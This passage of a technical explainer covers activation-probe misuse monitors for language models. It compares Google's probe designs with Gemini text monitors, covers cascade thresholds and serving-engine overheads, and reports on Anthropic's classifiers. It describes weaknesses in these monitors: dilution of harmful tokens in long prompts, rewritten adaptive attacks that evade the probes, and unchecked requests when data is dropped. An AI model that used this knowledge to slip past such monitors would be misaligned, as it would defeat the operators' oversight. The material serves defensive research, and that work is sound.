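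head score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

The probe adds up the scores of its ten heads, but the result is still an average in which every token gets some weight. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together they get 99.9% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt, but only 10% in one of 900,000 tokens.

The researchers' MultiMax design drops averaging altogether. Each head takes the score of its highest-scoring token:

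score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Extra text can't lower a MultiMax score, but it can raise it. In a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, one misleading token may be enough to trigger a head. One MultiMax probe flagged 8% of long ordinary prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes the attention average within a window of ten consecutive tokens, moves the window through the prompt one token at a time, and keeps the highest result:

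score of window t = Σ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ), for j from t − 9 to t

Prompt length no longer affects the average, because each window contains only ten tokens. A single odd token matters less than in MultiMax, unless it has most of the weight in its window.

These probes need more compute than a linear probe because they include a small network. On Gemma 2 9B, the same design would need about 740,000 FLOPs per token, which is roughly 100 times as many as a single-layer linear probe but only 0.004% of a forward pass. This is consistent with the paper's estimate that its probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a text monitor.

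Google also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of these further, and both resemble MultiMax. The final one also uses each head's lowest score and adjustable gates that strengthen or weaken the signals.

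### How the probes compared with Gemini

The table shows selected results. The three text monitors are Gemini models with written instructions for recognising cyberattacks.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.63% |
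| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Final AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
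| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The moving-average probe, which did well in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, found nearly all the long attacks in Google's tests but raised far too many false alarms, flagging 75% of the harmless security conversations. The plain attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the long ordinary prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that it flags too much on long inputs.

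The selected probe did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks, missing about 3% compared with Flash's 6%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14. Flash did better on attacks that emerge over a conversation, missing 14% compared with the probe's 26%. On known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%.

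If an operator blocked users based only on the selected probe's score, there would be many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would flag about 7,000 of every million short, ordinary prompts, while Flash would flag about 3,000.

The paper claims in the caption of its main chart and in one passage of the results that probes beat the language models, but in its own data both Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than any of the probes. The claim may come from an earlier draft, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the old weights, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers changed the weights because the old ones led to thresholds that missed too many attacks.

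The reported weighted errors also don't match the published formula. Applying the weights to all nine error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, instead of the reported 2.04% and 2.64%. Flash has the lower error either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The error bars are wide too. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another 100 starting points might produce a noticeably better or worse version. In repeated resampling of the results, the selected probe reliably beat the simpler designs but performed about as well as the AlphaEvolve probe.

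Poorly suited training settings may also have hurt the mean linear probe's results. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the researchers' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while a linear probe from earlier work reached about 0.95 on the same datasets. The researchers attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might improve the linear probe's results on short prompts, but they wouldn't prevent dilution in a million-token prompt.

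In that test, the plain attention probe did as well as any other when the training and test data were alike, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. The new design's window is useful when a service receives inputs much longer than those in training.

### Choosing the thresholds of a cascade

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with a text monitor in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the higher one. The text monitor classifies prompts with scores in between.

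A simple way to set the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal threshold. This ignores the fact that the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range than at the other. The researchers' method sets each threshold separately:

1. Sort the prompts by the probe's score and start by sending all of them to the text monitor.
2. Calculate L(a), the change in weighted error if the probe instead clears the a lowest-scoring prompts.
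3. Calculate R(b), the change in weighted error if the probe instead flags the b highest-scoring prompts.
4. For each number of escalations avoided, a + b, find the combination with the smallest total, L(a) + R(b).

The fourth step is quick because clearing prompts at the bottom doesn't affect the errors at the top. The software can extend whichever end adds less error for each escalation it avoids. Suppose clearing the next 100 prompts would add 0.01 percentage points of error (0.0001 per escalation avoided), while flagging the next 10 would add 0.005 (0.0005 per escalation avoided). The software would clear the 100 prompts first.

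The researchers first replace each of the two curves with its lower convex hull, the highest curve that stays on or below the original and whose slope never decreases. They then merge the straight segments of both hulls in order of slope. The whole calculation takes little more time than sorting the prompts.

Reaching some points on the merged curve requires randomly splitting prompts between two pairs of thresholds. In misuse monitoring, this randomness could help an attacker who tries repeatedly. However, the lowest error always falls at a corner of the curve, where a single fixed pair is enough.

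L(a) and R(b) can be negative where the probe corrects the text monitor's mistakes, so this cascade, like some of Anthropic's, can outperform the text monitor alone. Escalating prompts at random couldn't do this, because the expected error would fall between those of the two monitors. If a random 8% of prompts went to Flash, the weighted error would be about 2.59%, compared with 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. Any further improvement has to come from choosing which prompts to escalate.

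Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. Flash was also a better second monitor than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning text.

In the paper's main text, the best cascade escalates 8% of prompts to Flash, but in an appendix the same cascade escalates about 3%. If every prompt took the same compute to check, escalating 8% would use about 1/12 of the compute needed to run Flash on everything, and escalating 3% would use 1/33. The 1/50 figure would mean escalating only 2%. It could be for a cascade that uses less compute and still beats Flash but isn't the best one, or the escalated prompts could be shorter than average.

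The difference between escalating 8% and 3% of prompts matters more to an operator than the compute the probe uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the monitored model and the second monitor here, so escalating either share would add roughly the same percentage to the compute for reading prompts. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate on a live service, because by the paper's counts more than a third of its test prompts are attacks, a far higher share than in real traffic.

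The improvement over Flash is also uncertain. Most error bars for the cascades overlap, and the researchers drew the curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it would on new prompts. They argue this isn't a serious problem because they varied only one setting.

### The cost of training on long prompts

The attention probe trained on long prompts had a lower error than any probe trained only on short ones, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The extra cost comes from moving activations in and out of the chips' memory. At the width of Gemma 2 9B and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 6.5 gigabytes. If the 3,175 short training prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, their activations would take up 23 gigabytes in total, less than those for four long prompts.

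With short prompts, the software can load every activation once and keep it in memory for all 1,000 training steps. The activations from long prompts don't fit, so it has to load them in batches, training on each batch before replacing it with the next. Kramár and colleagues had to write special software for this, which increased chip utilisation about fivefold.

The extra training might be affordable for a single probe. If training on short prompts took two hours on an A100, the most that McKenzie and colleagues needed, training on long ones would take 44 hours and cost about $130 at $3 an hour. But searching through 2,500 designs would take 110,000 chip-hours instead of 5,000, and cost $330,000 instead of $15,000. Without the extra training, the AlphaEvolve probe came within 0.15 percentage points of the long-trained probe's weighted error, and the rolling-window probe came within 0.26.

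Even a team that trains only on short prompts needs activations from long ones to test its probes. At the width of Gemma 2 9B, the activations from about 1,000 long test prompts would take up more than 6 terabytes. The researchers' long test data didn't fit on one group of TPUs, so they divided it among many ordinary processors.

Google's researchers recommend running the large model once, saving the activations to disk, and using smaller machines for everything else. They trained their probes on a set of TPUs too small to host the full Gemini model, and tested them on ordinary processors. As with Gemma Scope, the saved activations can be reused for every new attempt. Storing them is practical because these probes use only one layer. Anthropic, whose newer probe uses every layer, recommends generating activations during training instead.

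A serving system may use different batch sizes or numerical precision from the system that saved the activations, which changes the activations slightly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across such configurations and found the differences harmless for probes that read a prompt. A team can therefore train these probes on saved activations without exactly matching the serving system's settings.

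### Updating an attention probe token by token

Kramár and colleagues show how to update an attention probe as each new token arrives, using two stored numbers per head instead of going back over every earlier token. Each new token changes the share of the weight that all the others receive, so recalculating from scratch each time would take a lot of computation on a million-token prompt and require the server to keep all the activations.

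The probe's query vector q is fixed after training, so the probe has to calculate each token's raw weight, exp(q · yⱼ), only once. As new tokens arrive, only the total of the weights changes. In a language model's attention step, each new token has its own query, which the model has to compare with all earlier tokens.

Let Z be the total of the raw weights so far and A the current average. When a token arrives with raw weight u and value v · y, the update is:

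new Z = Z + u

new A = A + (u / new Z) × (v · y − A)

For example, suppose Z is 4 and A is 0.2, and the next token has a raw weight of 6 and a value of 0.9. The new total is 10, so the token gets 60% of the weight, and the average moves 60% of the way from 0.2 to 0.9, which is 0.62. Recalculating the average from the beginning would give the same result.

The server can then discard the token's activation. Compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant. In practice, the software stores the logarithm of Z, because Z is a sum of many exponentials and could become too large for the number format.

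The rolling-window probe needs slightly more memory because it has to keep the weights and values of the last ten tokens and the highest window score so far. With ten heads, that is about 200 numbers per conversation, whereas the activation of a single token in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers at each layer. The method doesn't extend to probes with several layers of attention, because the later layers would depend on results that keep changing.

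### What Google has put into service

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" in Gemini products for the public. They don't say which probe design is used, or whether it works alone or in a cascade. They give no figures for the traffic it covers, the delay it adds or the number of prompts it flags. The claim shows that Google considered the overhead acceptable, but outsiders can't tell from it how large that overhead is.

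The experiments tested probes only on what users send to Gemini. A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer, but the researchers left probing Gemini's answers for future work. They also didn't test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through, even though the token-by-token method would let the probe keep a running score.

Attackers who adapt to the monitor remain a problem. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and Flash missed 21%. Gemini might still refuse to answer an attack that the monitor missed. A single attempt both passed the monitor and got a harmful answer from Gemini 20% of the time, or 26% after AlphaEvolve had improved the attacker's instructions. The researchers conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

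Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on safeguards that act while the model is running and on monitoring after launch. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, describes three real-time protections against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, the second uses internal components to catch dangerous inputs that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning as it continues. The internal components could be activation probes, but the news report doesn't call them that or state how much compute they use.

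## Measurements on serving software

The delay a probe adds to a live service has to be measured, because operation counts can't show it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives timings for a linear probe that uses every layer's activation at the last token of a prompt. The probe added 0.69 milliseconds on Llama-3.3-70B. An H100 running at half its peak speed would take about 3 nanoseconds to do the probe's 1.3 million operations, so nearly all of the delay must come from fetching activations and starting small operations on the chip.

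A delay that short hardly matters once per prompt, since processing a prompt typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. Repeating it for every token of an answer would matter more. The same probe added 0.38 milliseconds on Qwen3-1.7B, which would make an answer take about 8% longer if the model needed 5 milliseconds per token. Whether this slowdown occurs depends on how engineers fit the probe into the serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open engines.

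### Inside a serving engine

Researchers usually read activations with hooks, Python functions that run whenever part of the model finishes. Serving engines avoid returning to Python between layers because starting each operation separately wastes time, especially during decode, when the operations are short. They record the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it for each new token. A Python hook either doesn't run during the replay or forces the engine back to the slower method. Compilers also merge neighbouring operations, so some intermediate values never reach the chip's main memory.

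The remedy is to include the probe, or an operation that copies the activation, in the recorded graph. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built DMI-Lib to do this, as described in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B with a batch of 64 requests on an RTX 4090, capturing activations inside the graph slowed decode by 5%, while using Python callbacks slowed it by 64%. About 95% of the callback slowdown came from slower computation rather than moving data.

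Adding an operation can slightly change the model's output, because the compiler can no longer merge the steps on either side of it. On Qwen3-0.6B, capturing the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but capturing two of the vectors used in attention changed it at 16-bit precision.

Running a large model on several chips also makes its activations harder to capture. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer's parameters and computes a partial result, and the chips then add their results. A probe that reads a chip's result before this addition gets only part of the activation. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, on nodes of eight GPUs. Goodfire captured the residual stream after the addition, when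 every chip has a complete copy, so only one chip needs to run the probe. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute, also captures activations on only one chip.

Engines also merge tokens from unrelated conversations into one batch to make fuller use of the chips. Conversations can join or leave the batch at any step, and the engine may split a long prompt across several steps. The monitor must match each token to its conversation, or it could attribute one user's suspicious words to another. *vLLM-Lens* uses the engine's records of where each request begins in the batch. Goodfire labels each activation with its conversation and position, then reassembles them afterwards.

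### Cached prompts and rejected guesses

Engines use prefix caching to save compute. They keep the key-value cache for text the model has already processed and run the model only on new text. The cached text can be operator instructions that many conversations share, or earlier messages in the same conversation. The model doesn't recompute activations for cached tokens, so a probe can't score them again.

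A probe that scores only the last token isn't affected, because the engine must still process that token to start the answer. A probe that takes a maximum or average over the whole conversation has to resume from a saved state. Suppose a user mentions wanting to hurt a relative in one message and asks about aspirin doses in the next. The attention step carries some information from the earlier message into the new activations, but the probe loses the earlier message's high score unless the server saved it.

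The monitor's state can be very small. Anthropic's running average needs one number, and Google's streaming attention probe needs two per head. Saving a kilobyte of state after every 16 tokens would add about 0.02% to the memory Gemma 2 9B's key-value cache uses for those tokens. Implementing this is harder, because the serving engine has to save, reuse and delete the state together with the matching part of the cache. If the developer retrains the probe, the saved states no longer work with it.

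vLLM's built-in extraction tool saves the activations themselves. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the engine stores them as if they were the key-value cache of a small extra model, so prefix caching works without further changes. The method uses much more memory than saving scores. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for about 8,000 tokens, which adds roughly 22% to the memory that the key-value cache needs for the same text.

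The small extra model stands in for the draft model used in speculative decoding. The draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. This can make decoding two to five times faster. The main model also computes activations for the tokens it rejects, and a monitor must ignore these. Otherwise, a probe that keeps its highest score could flag a user for a token that never appeared in the answer.

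In vLLM, operators turn on activation extraction by selecting it as the speculative decoding method, so they presumably can't use a draft model at the same time. Losing a twofold speed-up from the draft model would slow serving far more than running the probe would. Engineers can avoid this by building the probe into the main model's graph, provided the probe updates its state only after the engine has accepted the tokens.

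### Moving activations off the chip

Copying activations to the host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators, produces a large stream of data. Kimi K2 Thinking has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. At two bytes per number and 10,000 tokens a second, the stream is:

7,168 × 2 bytes = 14,336 bytes, or about 14 KB, per token per layer

14,336 bytes × 10,000 tokens per second = about 143 MB per second for one layer

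143 MB per second × 61 layers = about 8.7 GB per second for all layers

If the probe runs on the accelerator and sends out one four-byte score per token, the stream is only 40 KB per second.

An H100's connection to its host can carry up to about 64 GB per second in each direction. At half its peak speed, an H100 running Gemma 2 9B could process prompts at about 30,000 tokens per second, and copying one activation vector per layer for each token would produce 9 GB per second. Copying seven vectors of that width per layer would fill the connection.

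The timing of the copy matters as much as its size. If the model has to wait while each activation travels to the host, the chip stands idle. Goodfire avoids this in three steps:

1. Copy the activation into a reserved area of the GPU's memory, which is fast, and let the model continue.
2. Have a separate thread on the host copy it from there into the host's memory.
3. Have another thread compress the data and write it to disk.

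With this method, one eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second while saving one layer's activations. Ten nodes could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, whereas a more naive approach on the same hardware would take close to a week. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, compared with the 43 terabytes given by the formula above. Goodfire was collecting activations from existing text to train an SAE, so its engineers needed only prefill and left out support for CUDA graphs. A monitor on a chatbot's answers also has to work during decoding, so it can't leave out that support.

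A reserved area of memory can hold short bursts of activations, but it fills up if they keep arriving faster than the connection can carry them. The software must then pause the model or discard activations. In a test that only processed prompts, Yu and colleagues captured values at 325 places, including the large tables of attention weights, which raised overhead to between 575% and 726%. Discarding the data for some requests reduced overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. A researcher may accept such gaps, but a safety monitor that discarded data would leave some users' requests unchecked when the service was busiest.

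### Overheads of existing tools

The table compares running a model on an H100 with each extraction tool to running the same model without extraction. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B with Hugging Face's software, at several batch sizes including 64. All the tools copied the activations to the host.

| Tool | Activations captured | Overhead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
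| DMI-Lib | One place per layer, plus two at the end | 1.0–3.3% | 1.9% |
| Hugging Face outputs, collected step by step | One place per layer, plus two at the end | 20.0–42.5% | 29.1% |
| NNsight | One place per layer, plus two at the end | 21.4–57.2% | 39.1% |
| DMI-Lib | Seven places per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 3.6% |
| PyTorch hooks | Seven places per layer | 34.0–59.8% | 46.9% |
| NNsight | Seven places per layer | 54.1–71.2% | 62.3% |

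NNsight is a Python library for inspecting and changing a model's internal values, and its flexibility is more useful in research than in a public service. With a compiled Qwen3-14B model on an 80-gigabyte H100, DMI-Lib reduced the largest possible batch only slightly, from 124 requests to 116.

The choice of tool made an even larger difference on a simulated live service. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents an IBM Research plug-in for reading and changing a model's internal values. When Yu and colleagues used it to copy activations from every layer at only one request a second, the median wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds, depending on the model, to 152–252 milliseconds. Each later token took five to eight times as long. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3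 milliseconds.

IBM's *vLLM Hook* page reports that the plug-in has lower latency than vLLM's built-in extraction when a user needs only the last token's activation, and that the plug-in's delay doesn't grow with prompt length. The built-in tool has to save activations for every token of the prompt. When it was introduced, it also made the engine wait while it wrote them to disk. vLLM's *Extract hidden states* recommends writing to part of the host's memory instead on a live server.

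vLLM's built-in tool saves activations only for the prompt, so it can't monitor answers. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, reports that DMI-Lib covers both prompts and answers. On Qwen3-4B, DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's tool. The extra data is helpful for research, but a monitor that uses one layer needs hardly any of it.

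*vLLM-Lens*, the AI Security Institute's plug-in for vLLM, can extract activations from a single layer. In a test with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B on one GPU, it made vLLM about 20% slower while saving one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 completions. It was still about eight times faster than Hugging Face's software and ten times faster than the version of NNsight then available for vLLM, although a newer version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU in an early test. The plug-in is designed for researchers who want to run probes on models with up to a trillion parameters, and it compresses each activation and returns it to them. A monitor that returned only scores would avoid most of that work.

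*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, presents a monitor built into the vLLM and SGLang engines. The monitor is a small network that uses activations from several layers. For each token, it outputs eight scores for the user's intent, one for the safety of the answer and one for the risk that the answer contains made-up information. The report puts the serving overhead at less than 0.5%, using the model Ling-3.0-flash in its main comparison. Because the probe runs next to the model and outputs only ten numbers per token, it avoids the copying that slows the extraction tools.

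### GateWatch

A public service may need many monitors, each for a different kind of misuse. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes a system designed to run 1,000 of them alongside one model. Each monitor is a short logical rule over SAE features, so an operator can see why it flagged a message.

A spam monitor might have two inputs. The first is true if a feature for special offers was active anywhere in the message, and the second is true if a feature for personal names was active at the last token. The monitor could flag a message if the first is true and the second is false. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

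The software builds a rule from labelled examples in four steps:

1. Run the examples through Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. Record whether each feature was active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens.
2. Rank these yes-or-no values by how much more often they are true for one label than for the other, and keep the highest-ranked ones.
3. Combine them into candidate rules with the logical operations AND, OR, NOT and XOR, where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true.
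4. Choose the candidate that is most accurate on a separate set of examples, subject to a limit on the number of operations.

Spanioli and David tried three ways of finding the rules in the third step. They converted trained linear classifiers into logic and removed the least useful parts, searched directly for short formulas, and trained a network in which each unit gradually converges to one logical operation. The direct search worked best on average.

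The tests covered 24 classification tasks, including spam, sentiment, grammar and paraphrases, most with about 1,000 training examples. Rules limited to five operations used an average of 3.8 features and reached a mean accuracy of 80.49%, which was 1.17 percentage points below probes that could use all 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 20. The rules matched or beat those probes on 10 tasks.

The rules had an advantage in this comparison because they could use all 42 layers and every token, while the SAE probes used only the last token at one layer. With the same limited access, the rules reached 74.02%, 7.64 points less than the SAE probes. The results also varied by task. The rules were 2.57 points more accurate than the SAE probes on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts appear in a text, such as spam detection, but 5.58 points less accurate on the other 11, which require comparing statements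 or reasoning about them.

A rule takes up 26 kilobytes on average, 99.98% less memory than a probe that keeps the full SAE encoder. Most of that saving comes from leaving out unused features, which SAE probes could also do. A probe that kept only its selected features would need about 1.8 megabytes, about 98% less than one with the full encoder.

Ordinary linear probes do even better, with a mean accuracy of 83.76% on layer 20 and a size of only 7 kilobytes each in the serving tests. GateWatch's advantage over them is that its rules are readable, though Spanioli and David haven't tested whether people understand the rules better than a linear probe's largest weights. The automatically written descriptions of SAE features are sometimes vague or wrong, which can make a correct rule misleading.

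### Serving 1,000 monitors

Spanioli and David measured serving costs for Gemma 2 9B in vLLM on one 80 GB A100, with batches of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives selected results for 1,000 monitors. Throughput and cache capacity are shares of their values without monitors. The last column shows the increase in 99th-percentile time per token (the time that only the slowest 1% exceeded) at eight requests a second.

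| 1,000 monitors | Weights | State per request | Cache capacity | Throughput | Increase in slow token times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, layer 20, last token | 6.8 MiB | None | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% |
| Linear probes, all layers and tokens, activations kept | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | Not tested |
| Linear probes, all layers and tokens, scores kept | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
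| Small neural networks, all layers and tokens | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
| SAE probes with selected features, all layers and tokens | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| GateWatch, all layers and tokens | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

The two versions of the all-layer linear probes have the same weights and differ only in what they store between tokens. One keeps an average activation for every layer, which takes 42 × 3,584 numbers, or 588 KiB at four bytes each. The other scores each activation as soon as its layer has run and keeps only an average score for each probe, which takes 3.9 KiB for 1,000 probes. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation.

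GateWatch stores even less because it keeps only whether each feature has been active, or a small count. It calculates each feature only once, even if several monitors use it. After the last layer, each monitor looks up its answer in a 64-entry table, which covers every combination of six yes-or-no inputs.

In these tests, throughput fell by much more than the added operations alone would account for. The 1,000 GateWatch monitors add about 0.15% to the model's operations but reduced throughput by 2.9%. The linear probes on layer 20 add 0.04% and reduced throughput by 1.9%. Both losses are still small for 1,000 monitors.

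The tests measured only serving overhead, since most of the 1,000 rules were artificial copies of 48 real ones, with different features substituted, and the linear probes outside layer 20 had random weights. Spanioli and David turned off prefix caching when measuring throughput, so the results don't include the work of saving and restoring monitor state. In a separate check of the real rules, 14 of 7,014 decisions in vLLM differed from those in ordinary research software.

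### Waiting for the monitor

An operator has to decide whether users should wait for the monitor's score. At 7 milliseconds per token, the speed of Llama-3.1-8B in Yu and colleagues' baseline, a 300-token answer takes about 2.1 seconds. If the service checks the whole answer before showing any of it, the user waits more than two seconds for the first word instead of a fraction of a second. If a probe runs while the model writes and its score arrives one token late, the user sees at most one extra token before the service stops the answer.

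For a chatbot, a short delay in the monitor's score is usually acceptable, since one more word rarely makes a harmful answer much more useful. An agent, however, can send an email or delete a file before a late check finishes. The operator can let the agent write without waiting but hold each tool call until the monitor has scored it, which adds the monitor's delay once per action instead of once per token.

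When a cascade holds a response until its second monitor finishes, a few users wait much longer than the average delay suggests. If 5% of requests wait half a second for a text monitor, the average delay across all requests is only 25 milliseconds. Operators therefore need to measure the slowest requests as well as the average.

A monitor that can stop an answer partway through also has to handle dangerous answers that begin harmlessly, for example with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry. Most training datasets label only the whole answer, and a probe trained with that label on every token would learn to flag ordinary chemistry. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a training method that gives more weight to the tokens the probe already scores as risky. Early in training, when those scores are still unreliable, the method weights all tokens equally.

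### Choosing what to read and store

Using more layers and tokens can make a monitor more accurate. GateWatch's accuracy, averaged over five versions, rose from 72.8% with the last token at layer 20 to 77.1% with the last token at every layer, and to 79.3% with all tokens. For an ordinary linear probe on the accelerator, using more layers adds little overhead if the software scores each activation immediately. An operator who has to copy activations to the host has a stronger reason to use only one layer.

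Checking only some tokens proportionally reduces the volume of activations copied, but it could miss the few words that reveal a harmful request. When the probe runs on the accelerator, skipping tokens saves so little that an operator might as well check them all.

At 10,000 tokens a second, storing the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 12 terabytes a day, while storing a four-byte score for every token would take about 3.5 gigabytes. An operator could keep scores for every token and activations only for flagged conversations. If those conversations contained 0.1% of tokens, their activations would take up about 12 gigabytes a day.

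*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations during decode slowed generation substantially and was the main computational burden in the researchers' local runs on H100 and L40S chips, rather than ordinary decoding. The project stored about 3 terabytes of data, which took several weeks to months to generate and extract.

### Keeping probes accurate after an update

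A probe is fitted to one model's representation of a concept, and updating the model can change that representation. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models and tested the same probes again. The 2,520 tests cover four monitoring tasks, six layers and 12 kinds of update, with five versions of each probe.

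Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of those tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional parameters, did so in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the model was quantized. In about one in seven fine-tuning tests, AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantization.

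| Monitor | Median AUROC before update | Tests where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| Private information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |

A probe that still works after one model update may work less well after a different one. Duan's refusal probes, trained on XSTest, were the most stable. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.1 points after the model was fine-tuned on only 256 examples of refusals. Quantization alone didn't cause a comparable drop in that study either.

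A monitor can stop working properly after a model update even if its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC reflects only how the scores are ranked. If an update raised every score by 0.1, the ranking would not change, but more harmless messages would cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore compares detection and false alarms at a fixed threshold before and after an update. It also cites a study in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after researchers pruned the model by removing some of its parameters.

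Operators can often repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fitted a table of weights that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe can score the converted activations. In a separate set of 216 tests, the probe needed repair in 111, and this method repaired it in all of them. Duan used a fairly lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC. But the private-information probes, which had lost the most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

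For a linear probe with weights w, the conversion doesn't have to add any work for each token. If x is the new activation, then:

w · (A x) = (Aᵀ w) · x

The developer can calculate Aᵀ w once and use it as the probe's new weights. The repaired probe takes the same compute as the old one, although the operator still has to test it on labelled examples and reset its threshold. Duan tested only updates that kept the same architecture, so a company that replaces its model with a new generation should expect to retrain its probes.

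## Reports from systems in use

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for an activation probe on a commercial service. In December 2025, the company ran a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a text monitor, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports added compute of roughly 1%.

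### Three earlier versions

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were two text monitors, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written "constitution" that lists what Claude may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic, the monitors reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

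Checking inputs and outputs separately was a weakness, because a monitor without access to the request can classify a harmful answer as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output monitors with a single "exchange classifier" that processes both and keeps checking the answer as it is generated. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new monitor used 50% more compute than the two it replaced. Because that increase applies only to the monitors, it would raise the total overhead from about 24% of the model's compute to about 36%.

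The third version was the cascade of two text monitors, with the smaller one screening all traffic. It used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. Much of that saving came from newer models and better serving software, since the updated second monitor needed only a third of the old one's compute even without a cascade. The fourth version used a probe for the screening instead.

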